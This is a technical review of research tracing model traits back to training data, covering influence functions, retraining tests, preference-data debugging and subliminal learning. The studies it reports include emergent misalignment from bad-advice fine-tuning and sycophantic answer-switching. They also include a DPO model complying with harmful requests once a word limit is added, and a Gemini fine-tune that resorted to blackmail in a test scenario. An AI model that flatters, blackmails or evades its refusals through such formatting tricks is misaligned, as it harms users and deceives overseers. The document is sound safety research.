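Paulo and colleagues ran all of these tests on a version of Olmo 3 7B that had been through SFT but no later training. Each of their three datasets contains 6,000 examples of bad advice. The team trained on 5,900 of them, held out the other 100 for evaluation, and ran each filtering condition twelve times. For a baseline they used WildGuard, the harmfulness classifier, ranking examples by the probabilities behind its labels. The results for career advice were:

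| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All the examples | About 45% |
| Random fifth removed | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential fifth removed | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth removed | Nearly 55% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rates most harmful removed | No significant change |
| Fifth that WildGuard rates least harmful removed | About 47% |

Two datasets of the same size, both made up entirely of bad advice, produced models almost 15 points apart. The number of training steps does not explain the gap, since repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number made little difference. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing.

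A model trained without the most influential fifth of the examples still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the other four-fifths were enough to produce most of the trait. A model trained only on the least influential examples also became misaligned, although these examples seem to have diluted the effect of the others in the full dataset.

The tests that kept only part of the data are consistent with these results. One pass over 1% of the examples, or 59 pieces of advice, was too little to cause much misalignment. A random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the team selected. When the team repeated the examples to match the full number of training steps, the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% caused almost none.

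In the bin test, the most influential tenth of the examples raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. The rate tended to fall across the whole ranking, though not at every step. WildGuard's scores also put the examples in roughly the right order, but the differences between bins were mostly smaller.

Attribution did better than WildGuard at distinguishing among harmful examples, but the two performed about equally well on the mixed dataset of good and bad advice. WildGuard's makers did not design its probabilities for ranking pieces of bad advice, and Paulo and colleagues think a better harmfulness baseline may exist.

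EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients at the final checkpoint and ignores the Hessian. Most of the useful information in this setting seems to be in the directions of the gradients.

The texts only partly explain the scores. One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another tells someone returning to work to claim that they spent the gap undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. An LLM judge's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. The team cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

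The scores may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task of giving bad career advice, and not only how far its effect spreads to other subjects. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice a little less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

### Using one model's scores for another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad advice made all of them more misaligned. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the data produced a less misaligned model than removing the least influential fifth.

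Influence scores varied more between models than between training runs of the same model. Scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and it was negative for some pairs for career or education advice. When the team filtered Olmo's training data using another model's scores, the difference between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

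Scores did not reliably transfer better within a model family than between families. One model's scores could also work well for a second model even when the second model's scores worked poorly for the first. A developer who computes scores on a small, inexpensive model may get a useful first filter for a larger one, but can't assume that the same examples matter most in both.

### The linear datamodeling score

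Studies that compare attribution methods often summarize accuracy in a single number, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the measured behaviour.
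3. Predict the result for each subset $S$ by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of its examples: $\hat F(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by measured behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If there are several queries, average the correlations.

A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. With 100 subsets and five models for each, the test takes 500 training runs.

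Without enough runs per subset, even a perfect method gets a low score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much lower. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average for each subset, then averaging only $R$ runs gives

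$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

This is exact for an ordinary correlation and nearly right for the rank correlation. For a small image classifier, the team measured $\lambda$ at 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.85 and 0.96. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their method reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

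For traits, $\lambda$ could be large. Removing a random fifth of the career advice barely changed the misalignment rate, which suggests that models trained on different random subsets would be similar, and most of the variation between them would be noise. Removing the top-ranked examples produces a much larger change, so it suits traits better when researchers can do only a few dozen retraining runs.

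The LDS also assumes that effects add up. Suppose a trait appears only if the training data includes both a story about a frightened computer and a dialogue in which an assistant talks about itself. Two stories and two dialogues make six possible pairs, and only the four that combine a story with a dialogue produce the trait. Each document appears in two successful pairs and one unsuccessful one, so all four get the same score. Every pair then has the same sum, so the sums can't predict which pairs produce the trait. In an experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model that predicted the result for each subset directly had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the retraining results. Reducing the same model to individual scores and adding them up lowered the correlation to 0.39.

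Because the LDS compares only rankings, it does not check whether the predicted effects are the right size. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged, although the method would then predict that removing a document has ten times the effect.

### An early negative result

Before the work on bad advice, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), a widely cited study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, had concluded that influence functions mostly fail on these models. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and tried to trace the models' outputs to the right group of training examples. They tested a plain product of gradients and two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian, LiSSA and DataInf, and compared them with RepSim, which matches examples by the similarity of the model's internal activations.

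The table shows how often the top-ranked example came from the expected group, for Llama 2:

| Task | Influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Find harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 93–95% | 98% |
| Find harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0–7% | 98% |
| Match the emotion in a sentence | 27–33% | 89% |
| Match a type of sentence transformation | 14–39% | 100% |
| Match a type of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
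| Match a hidden trigger phrase, one trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
| Match a hidden trigger phrase, five triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

In one case, the model gave instructions for insider trading. DataInf traced this to an answer about recycling paper, and the other two influence methods traced it to an explanation of linear regression. RepSim found a harmful example about identity theft.

Most of these tests measure resemblance, because they count an example as influential if it belongs to the same group as the output. As in the tests of RepT, similar prompts favoured the method that compares activations, RepSim. But Li and colleagues also retrained models on only the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, models trained on RepSim's selections did better than those trained on the influence methods' selections, so the influence methods had missed useful examples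 as well as similar ones. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

The team suggested three reasons for the failure. The first was that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has few directions with any curvature, so after adding damping $\lambda$ (not the noise ratio above), $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the curvature correction does almost nothing. This would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results. But the approximation is accurate only where the curvature is small compared with the damping. It can fail along the few curved directions, which is where training gradients tend to lie. Along a direction with curvature 10 and damping of 0.1, for example, the correct factor is about 0.1, while the approximation gives 10.

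Their second reason was that a fine-tuned model may not have converged. During training, the influence methods had low and unstable accuracy, whereas RepSim's accuracy stayed high.

The third reason was that changes in a model's parameters may not reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones each moved Llama's parameters a distance of 0.13, but the first model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests and the second with 91%. This comparison uses only the length of the change. Influence functions also account for its direction by multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour, so two changes of the same length can have very different predicted effects.

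The later results on bad advice show that influence scores can predict the effects of retraining on models of this size. The Hessian again added little, which matches one of the 2024 findings. The newer study used a judge-weighted query instead of the loss on a single reply, and its gradient-similarity method removed the advantage of examples with large gradients. Either change could have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether it did.

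In a more controlled test, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and worded the test questions unlike any training document. RepSim did poorly in every setting, which suggests that its earlier success depended on prompts that resembled the training documents. Gradient methods also struggled, especially with many documents per fact. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found fell from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC and from about 90% to less than 10% for TRAK.

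Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the loss function. If the model predicts a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

At $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient a hundredfold. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so those tokens barely affect the score. Using the loss on the right-hand side, which lacks this factor, and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate set of facts, changing the loss alone improved the retraining results of all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times. Some failures that seemed to be evidence against influence functions in general may therefore have come from choices that are easy to change.

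### Why frontier pretraining can't be tested this way

Researchers can retrain a small adapter hundreds of times, but not a frontier model. The Olmo team estimated that training one 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million. At that rate, 500 runs on half the data each would cost nearly $700 million, and frontier models are more expensive.

Researchers can retrain smaller models instead. Dai and colleagues could retrain theirs from scratch because each had only 67 million parameters. But the top-ranked documents change with model size, and the bad-advice scores transferred only partly between models. A successful test on a small model is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for any particular list of documents for a larger model.

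LoRA experiments keep the large model but don't test the role of its pretraining. Searching a sample of the corpus makes pretraining data manageable but leaves documents outside the sample unscored. To compensate, researchers can group similar documents and average their scores, which gives a steadier estimate for a kind of text but no longer supports claims about single documents.

### Unlearning parts of a pretraining corpus

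In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues combined sampling and grouping to study what they call "capability provenance" in Olmo 3 7B. They needed a fully open model to confirm that it had trained on the documents they were scoring, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026).

The model's pretraining corpus contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. The team sorted the web pages and PDFs among them by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 regions, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, for a total of 5.68 million, or about 0.45% of the corpus. They used TrackStar to score each document's influence on four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each region. Two benchmarks test reasoning, one about social situations (SocialIQA) and one about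 science (ARC-Challenge). The other two test knowledge of social science and of science and engineering.

Social reasoning stood out from the other three benchmarks. Its most influential region was customer-support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average region for social reasoning but well below average for both knowledge benchmarks. The knowledge and science-reasoning benchmarks drew most on documentation and similar technical text. Across all 576 regions, the profile for social reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any of the other three.

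Matlin and colleagues tested these scores without repeating pretraining by using unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they made the model unlearn either the documents with the most influence on a benchmark or random documents from the same topic, and measured how much its accuracy on the benchmark fell.

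Unlearning the influential documents clearly damaged social reasoning more than unlearning random documents did. The evidence was weak for science and engineering knowledge, where one statistical test showed a difference and another did not. There was no significant difference for social-science knowledge, and for science reasoning, unlearning the influential documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The unlearning results therefore support the regional profile well for only one of the four benchmarks, though all four profiles may look equally clear.

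The experiment uses unlearning to change a finished model. Ai2 describes this as deleting the data that shaped an ability, but deletion would have changed how the model developed. A model might lose some social reasoning when it unlearns literary dialogue because the two rely on the same internal mechanisms, even if it first acquired that ability from other text. The test is also not fully independent of the scores. TrackStar gives higher scores to documents whose gradients align with the benchmark's, so unlearning those documents should hurt benchmark performance almost by construction. The null results show that this doesn't always happen, but they don't remove the problem.

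Averaging scores by region ignores how much text each region contains. A region with 10,000 documents and one with 10 million can have the same average score, even though the larger one may have contributed far more to the model. The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours and covered abilities that benchmarks can measure with fixed answers. Tracing a disposition would need a query that also covers open-ended replies.

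### Predicting the effects of preference data

Another way to check claims about training data is to make a prediction before training and then train once. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents such a method for DPO. It summarizes the SAE work on preference data by Bhalla and colleagues. Goodfire is building the method into a product.

The main experiment used Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 response pairs. The team started with Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and clustered its SAE features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the response pairs by subject. For each group, they calculated how much more often a feature cluster was active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

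Suppose that among requests framed as fiction, features for refusal are active in 20% of the preferred responses and 60% of the rejected ones. The difference is $-0.4$. If there is no difference elsewhere, the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less.

The team then ran DPO, sampled responses from the model before and after, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. These prompt groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have too little effect to measure clearly.

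The second version still found behaviours that a general evaluation would miss. DPO barely changed the model's overall sycophancy, but the model began to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. It also added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links the team inspected were invented.

To create a test with a known answer, the team rewrote responses to 5% of the prompts in both the SFT and DPO data to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses on one set of prompts. Changing the training process greatly reduced these mentions. The researchers already knew the trait and had built a vector for it from separate examples, so the result is better evidence that they could suppress a known trait than that they could discover an unknown one.

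The $R^2$ of 0.9 shows that features more common in preferred responses tend to become more common in the model's own responses, but it does not measure how well the method identifies the responsible examples. Two groups of examples might promote the same feature, and the prediction could be right overall even if only one group had any effect. To test a particular group, researchers have to train without it or change what the model learns from it. The team did this for several behaviours, and it worked well for safety refusals but only partly for most of the prompt-specific behaviours.

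The team also measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, using the same features they had used to make the predictions. The method therefore works best when the data openly shows what the model will learn. If preferred responses contained insecure code, the features for that kind of code would become more active, but the comparison would not predict hostility towards humans unless the code already activated features related to malice.

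## Whether a trait comes from a few examples or from the whole dataset

A retraining test can fail even when the ranking used to filter the data is right, because the remaining examples may be enough to teach the trait. To interpret a failed test, researchers need to know how many examples show the trait and how many of them a model needs to learn it.

### Necessary and sufficient examples

A set of examples is sufficient for a trait if training on it alone produces the trait, and necessary if training on everything else does not. Suppose a dataset consists of 1,000 examples that each teach flattery, and any 50 of them are enough to make a model flatter its users. A random 5% of the dataset is then sufficient, but a set must contain at least 951 examples to be necessary. Removing 10% of the examples doesn't remove the trait, because 900 remain. A single example makes a difference only when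 exactly 49 others are present, so in the full dataset each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though together they are the only cause of the trait.

If these 1,000 examples are mixed with 19,000 harmless ones, the top 10% of an attribution ranking might contain 900 of them. This is a good ranking, since flattery is nine times as common in the top 10% as in the whole dataset. But retraining without the top 10% leaves 100 flattering examples, and the model flatters as much as it would after a random removal. If the top 10% had contained 951 of them, removing it would have eliminated the trait. When data are this redundant, we can't use a null result to tell a good ranking from a useless one.

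Real traits are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. Suppose instead that a model trained on $n$ flattering examples flatters its users at the rate

$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+10},$$

which is 83% for 50 examples and 99% for 1,000. An influence function estimates the slope of this curve at the full dataset, where one more example adds about 0.001 percentage points. Adding up the scores of all 1,000 examples gives a total effect of one point, but removing them all would lower the rate by 99. Each score is accurate for its own example, but it is far too small to check by retraining.

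The bad-advice data that Paulo and colleagues used was redundant in this way, since a random 5% of it caused at least as much misalignment as the full dataset.

### A harmful habit concentrated in part of the data

Some traits depend heavily on a small part of the data. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced one of them in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, refuses most harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complies with some of them if the user adds a formatting instruction. Both versions refused every plain request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "no more than 50 words", the SFT model still refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Nobody planted this behavior, so it is a more realistic test than a deliberately poisoned dataset.

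The method compares the change in the model with the contrast inside each preference pair. Let $a(p,y)$ be the SFT model's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens, when it reads prompt $p$ and response $y$. The team generated 8,000 harmful prompts and found 150 on which only the DPO model complied, and only with the format instruction present. Averaging the difference between the two models' responses to these prompts gives a vector for the habit:

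$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(p_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-a(p_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big].$$

Each training pair has a vector of its own, the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one:

$$d=a(p,y^+)-a(p,y^-).$$

The attribution score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and $d$. A high score means that the pair's preferred response differs from its rejected response in the same way that DPO changed the model. As a check, the team added $v$ to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when the requests included a format instruction.

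In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asks for something harmful or explicit, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response is the one that refuses, so the dataset was pushing the model both toward complying and toward refusing.

The team then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model. They tested the resulting models on 120 prompts of this type from real conversations with chatbots. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Ranking the pairs with an LLM judge or a gradient-based method instead led to smaller reductions, although both did better than the vector in the smallest removal the team tried. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the vector, $320 with the gradients and $500 with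 the judge.

Switching the preferred and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Switching the labels removes the pairs' original effect and also trains the model to refuse, so the 63% reduction from removing the pairs is the better estimate of how much they contributed.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that included a response from any of four language models, out of the 20 that wrote the responses. If all 20 wrote equally many, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, so the figure is not directly comparable with the other two. The four models to drop also differed between rankings.

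Goodfire likewise traced a loss of safeguards to recognizable groups of pairs in the Olmo 3 preference data. Many of these pairs use a fictional setting to excuse a harmful request, and the preferred response complies. In both datasets, an attentive reader could see what was wrong with the pairs. Even so, removing 30,000 such pairs from OLMo 2's data left more than a third of its habit in place.

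### Sycophancy spread across a preference dataset

The same method failed on another trait. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer and followed each with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

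The team built a vector for this change and ranked the preference pairs by their similarity to it, as Xiao and Aranguri had done. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. Reading the pairs would also reveal little, because the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, and the assistant does not give up a correct answer in any of those 11.

To see how much data the trait requires, they ran DPO on random samples of different sizes. The samples came from the half of the dataset in which one large model wrote all the preferred responses and one small model wrote all the rejected ones.

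| Random pairs used for DPO | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Unlike in the flattery example, where a small random sample was enough, 10,000 pairs have little effect here. The trait keeps growing with more data, and it takes about 75,000 pairs to match the model trained on the full dataset, so each pair seems to contribute a little.

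Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could remove over 70% of the dataset without reducing sycophancy, but that depends on which 70% the developer removes. The 75,000 pairs all came from the half that produces more sycophancy, and training on only the other half gave a rate of 21%. A random 30% of the whole dataset would include pairs from both halves and might produce less sycophancy than the 75,000 pairs did.

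The curve also makes the failed removal less informative than it seems. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves about 200,000, so the removal might have had no visible effect even if the ranking had put somewhat stronger pairs at the top. Another of the team's tests avoids this problem by using a smaller dataset. They wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure and measured how much it raised the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. They then trained on the 25,000 pairs with the largest shift. At that size, the rate is still rising steeply, so a more sycophantic subset should stand out. With the standard Olmo settings, the selected pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random pairs, and with more aggressive settings the difference was less than three points. The same selection method did work on an older preference dataset.

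Two methods therefore failed to find a concentrated source, which is fairly strong evidence that there isn't one, though both may have been designed to detect the wrong signal. The data as a whole is certainly a cause, because reversing every label in the half with the two fixed models brought the rate down to 0.6%. The team tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

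Traits can also be spread throughout each response, which makes them harder to filter out. A filter can delete the few words that mention a goblin, but a formal tone runs through every sentence. Bhalla and colleagues planted several traits in 5% of their prompts, including goblins, cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. For the broad traits, removing the individual tokens that expressed them was less reliable than the other interventions they tried, such as adding a prompt during training that explicitly asks for the trait.

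### Filtering everyday assistant behaviours

Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to filter ordinary behaviours out of a general fine-tuning dataset. They started with Olmo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that had taught the released model to reason and answer questions. They picked seven behaviours that became more common during this training: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, referring to ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else.

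For each behaviour, they ranked the examples separately with EK-FAC, a probe, differences in activations and an LLM judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. Except for refusal, none of the methods did better than random removal more than rarely. The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to produce a proper assistant, and the model scored like the midtrained one on the other behaviours too.

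The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". After the team removed 2,500 examples, the model still used the phrase as often as before. The 50 may still have mattered, because the rankings may have missed some of them. The judge, for instance, was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference to the user. Deleting every example with the phrase would have been a cleaner test.

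#### A control with a known source

To check that their methods could find a source at all, the team mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove half the data:

| Method of removal | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
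| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe worked well, so these methods can be useful despite the failures on everyday behaviours. EK-FAC found many more of the risky examples than chance would have, but with 800 answers per condition, its advantage over random removal is only about one standard error. Removing examples by activation differences left more risky ones than EK-FAC did but still halved the misalignment, so the misalignment may depend on which risky examples remain as well as how many. However, the team doesn't report how much these rates vary between training runs.

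The control is also much easier than the main experiment. Half of the control's data comes from a single source with an obvious fault, so a method only has to separate that half from ordinary conversation. The examples that teach a model to present both sides of an argument have no comparable feature that sets them apart.

#### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee next trained the midtrained model on only one category of data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. The behaviours generally still appeared. A model fine-tuned only on code leaned liberal and presented both sides of political questions. Bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

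Refusal was also the behaviour that filtering could reduce. The team took the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal and added them to the unrelated coding data, which was enough to make the model start refusing again. It refused more often than the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%.

#### The bold-text test

Bold text is easy to recognize in training data because a pair of asterisks marks each end. The team reported removing these markers, leaving the examples otherwise unchanged, and retraining. The share of answers containing bold text did not fall.

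In a reader's quick replication, carried out with Claude, removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold. The reader understood the original test to have changed only the coding data. The original midtrained model used bold in 29% of its answers before fine-tuning and 96% after, whereas the reader measured 69% before fine-tuning. The reader suggested that different questions might explain the gap and warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. Until someone repeats the test with shared code, the original result is weak support for the claim that bold text is impossible to filter out.

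### A signal in all the data or a character already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their results. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through a faint signal in nearly all examples. Or the midtrained model may already contain an assistant character with these behaviours, which almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses would elicit. In the second case, the fine-tuning data causes the model to act as an assistant, but no example needs to teach it to present both sides.

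Both explanations predict that filtering will fail and that training on code will produce the behaviours. To tell them apart, the team looked for the behaviours in the midtrained model. This model often drifts off topic, and only 14.5% of its responses scored as usable answers from an assistant. When the researchers started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour they report except refusal, which the added word did not affect. The gap closed completely for some behaviours but remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that training on code had produced less strongly.

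In another test, they cut off the released model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had each model continue from there. The midtrained model again showed most of the behaviours, except refusal and validating feelings, which seem to come from fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that generic habits, such as presenting both sides, come from a character the model already had. It doesn't explain why the model validates feelings, which fine-tuning apparently taught but filtering failed to remove. That behaviour may depend on a signal spread over many examples, or the methods may have missed its source.

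The team also repeated parts of the experiment on a model that had been pretrained but not midtrained. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviours, so midtraining can't be their only source. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings. But models with lower scores for a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, which could explain some of the improvement.

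The same problem affects the main experiment. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses scored as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the released Olmo model. Making such a model a slightly better or worse assistant could change several scores at once. When the team removed increasing amounts of the data that the judge linked to presenting both sides, the behaviour declined at the same pace as when they removed data at random, as one would expect if the model was just becoming less like an assistant.

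One reader of the post also objected that Olmo's midtraining already includes a lot of data resembling the fine-tuning set, so filtering only that set leaves similar examples in place. Another proposed that both explanations are partly right. Small cues throughout the data could make a certain character more likely, and the model would then also pick up that character's other habits. That reader was unsure what experiment could refute the idea. In reply to a question, the team agreed that their results don't show what filtering pretraining data would do.

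### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Whether a set of examples is necessary for a trait also depends on what replaces it. For *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind fine-tuned a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, with responses from either a newer Gemini model or the original Olmo dataset. With Gemini's responses, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the Olmo responses, it largely did neither.

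For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's to the rest was enough to produce the confusion about dates. Using Olmo's responses to these prompts and Gemini's to the rest prevented it. But when the team dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the confusion remained. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 roleplay prompts.

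Dropping the prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to treat dates, so it has to generalize from Gemini's other responses, which apparently lead it to the same behaviour. Replacing the dropped responses with Olmo's shows it a different way to act. The team doesn't yet know whether the behaviour returns because the model infers a whole character from the remaining data or because that data contains milder versions of the same behaviour. The difference between dropping and replacing may also help explain why switching labels worked better than removing pairs in OLMo 2.

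Google DeepMind concludes that most attribution methods, which predict the effect of removing a small amount of data, suit a trait that depends on a few examples but not one that any sufficiently large part of the dataset would produce. The team's preliminary results suggest that a model can have traits of quite different kinds. When they randomly replaced Olmo responses with Gemini's, confusion about dates increased smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail seemed to need fewer of them. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase blackmail.

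### Attribution decay in image generators

Work on image generators suggests that redundancy grows with dataset size. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated image could change if the training data had been missing a single picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. They kept the random noise that starts generation the same, so any difference came from the model.

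Retraining without each unit in turn would have taken too much compute, so the team built each generator from several smaller models, trained them on different overlapping parts of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on that artist's work. They assigned the data so that at least one model trained on each other artist's work stayed on.

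They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a generator had trained on, the less any single omission could change its output, a pattern they call attribution decay. One generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image whose closest training picture was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left the image largely unchanged. In a set of simple black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed.

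Dai and Gifford tested whether the effect of removing one image shrinks only because that image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided a collection of digit images into 96 units and varied how many images each contained, so that removing one unit always took out about the same proportion of the data. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew. A small test with fully retrained models also showed this decay. They suspect that the features that matter to a model are repeated throughout its training data. If so, language models should show the same decay, and removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

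Their experiments did not test either prediction. They measured changes in individual images, whereas a trait is a rate over many outputs. They also removed only one unit at a time. An image that barely changes when any one artist is removed might look very different if the generator had been trained without any landscapes.

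## Traits passed on by text that does not mention them

A model can pick up a trait from text in which no reader finds that trait, unlike redundant data, where the trait is hard to filter out but a reader can usually recognize the examples that teach it. The known cases come from distillation, where developers train one model (the student) on responses written by another (the teacher). Even open models depend on distillation. According to Google DeepMind, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

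When text passes on a trait without mentioning it, this undermines the usual ways of checking an attribution. An LLM judge can't detect the trait in the training responses, and a researcher who reads the top-ranked examples can't tell a correct ranking from a random one.

### Subliminal learning

A model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up a trait that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeat the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers tell a model in its system prompt that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to write sequences of numbers. They delete any output that refers to the animal and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal,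 it tends to name the owl. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning.

The transfer of a trait through text that does not mention it depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that the transferred preference almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on text from GPT-4o. In a much simpler setting, Chauhan and Shah report in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* that a small network trained on pure noise can acquire its teacher's ability to classify digits, provided both networks started from the same weights.

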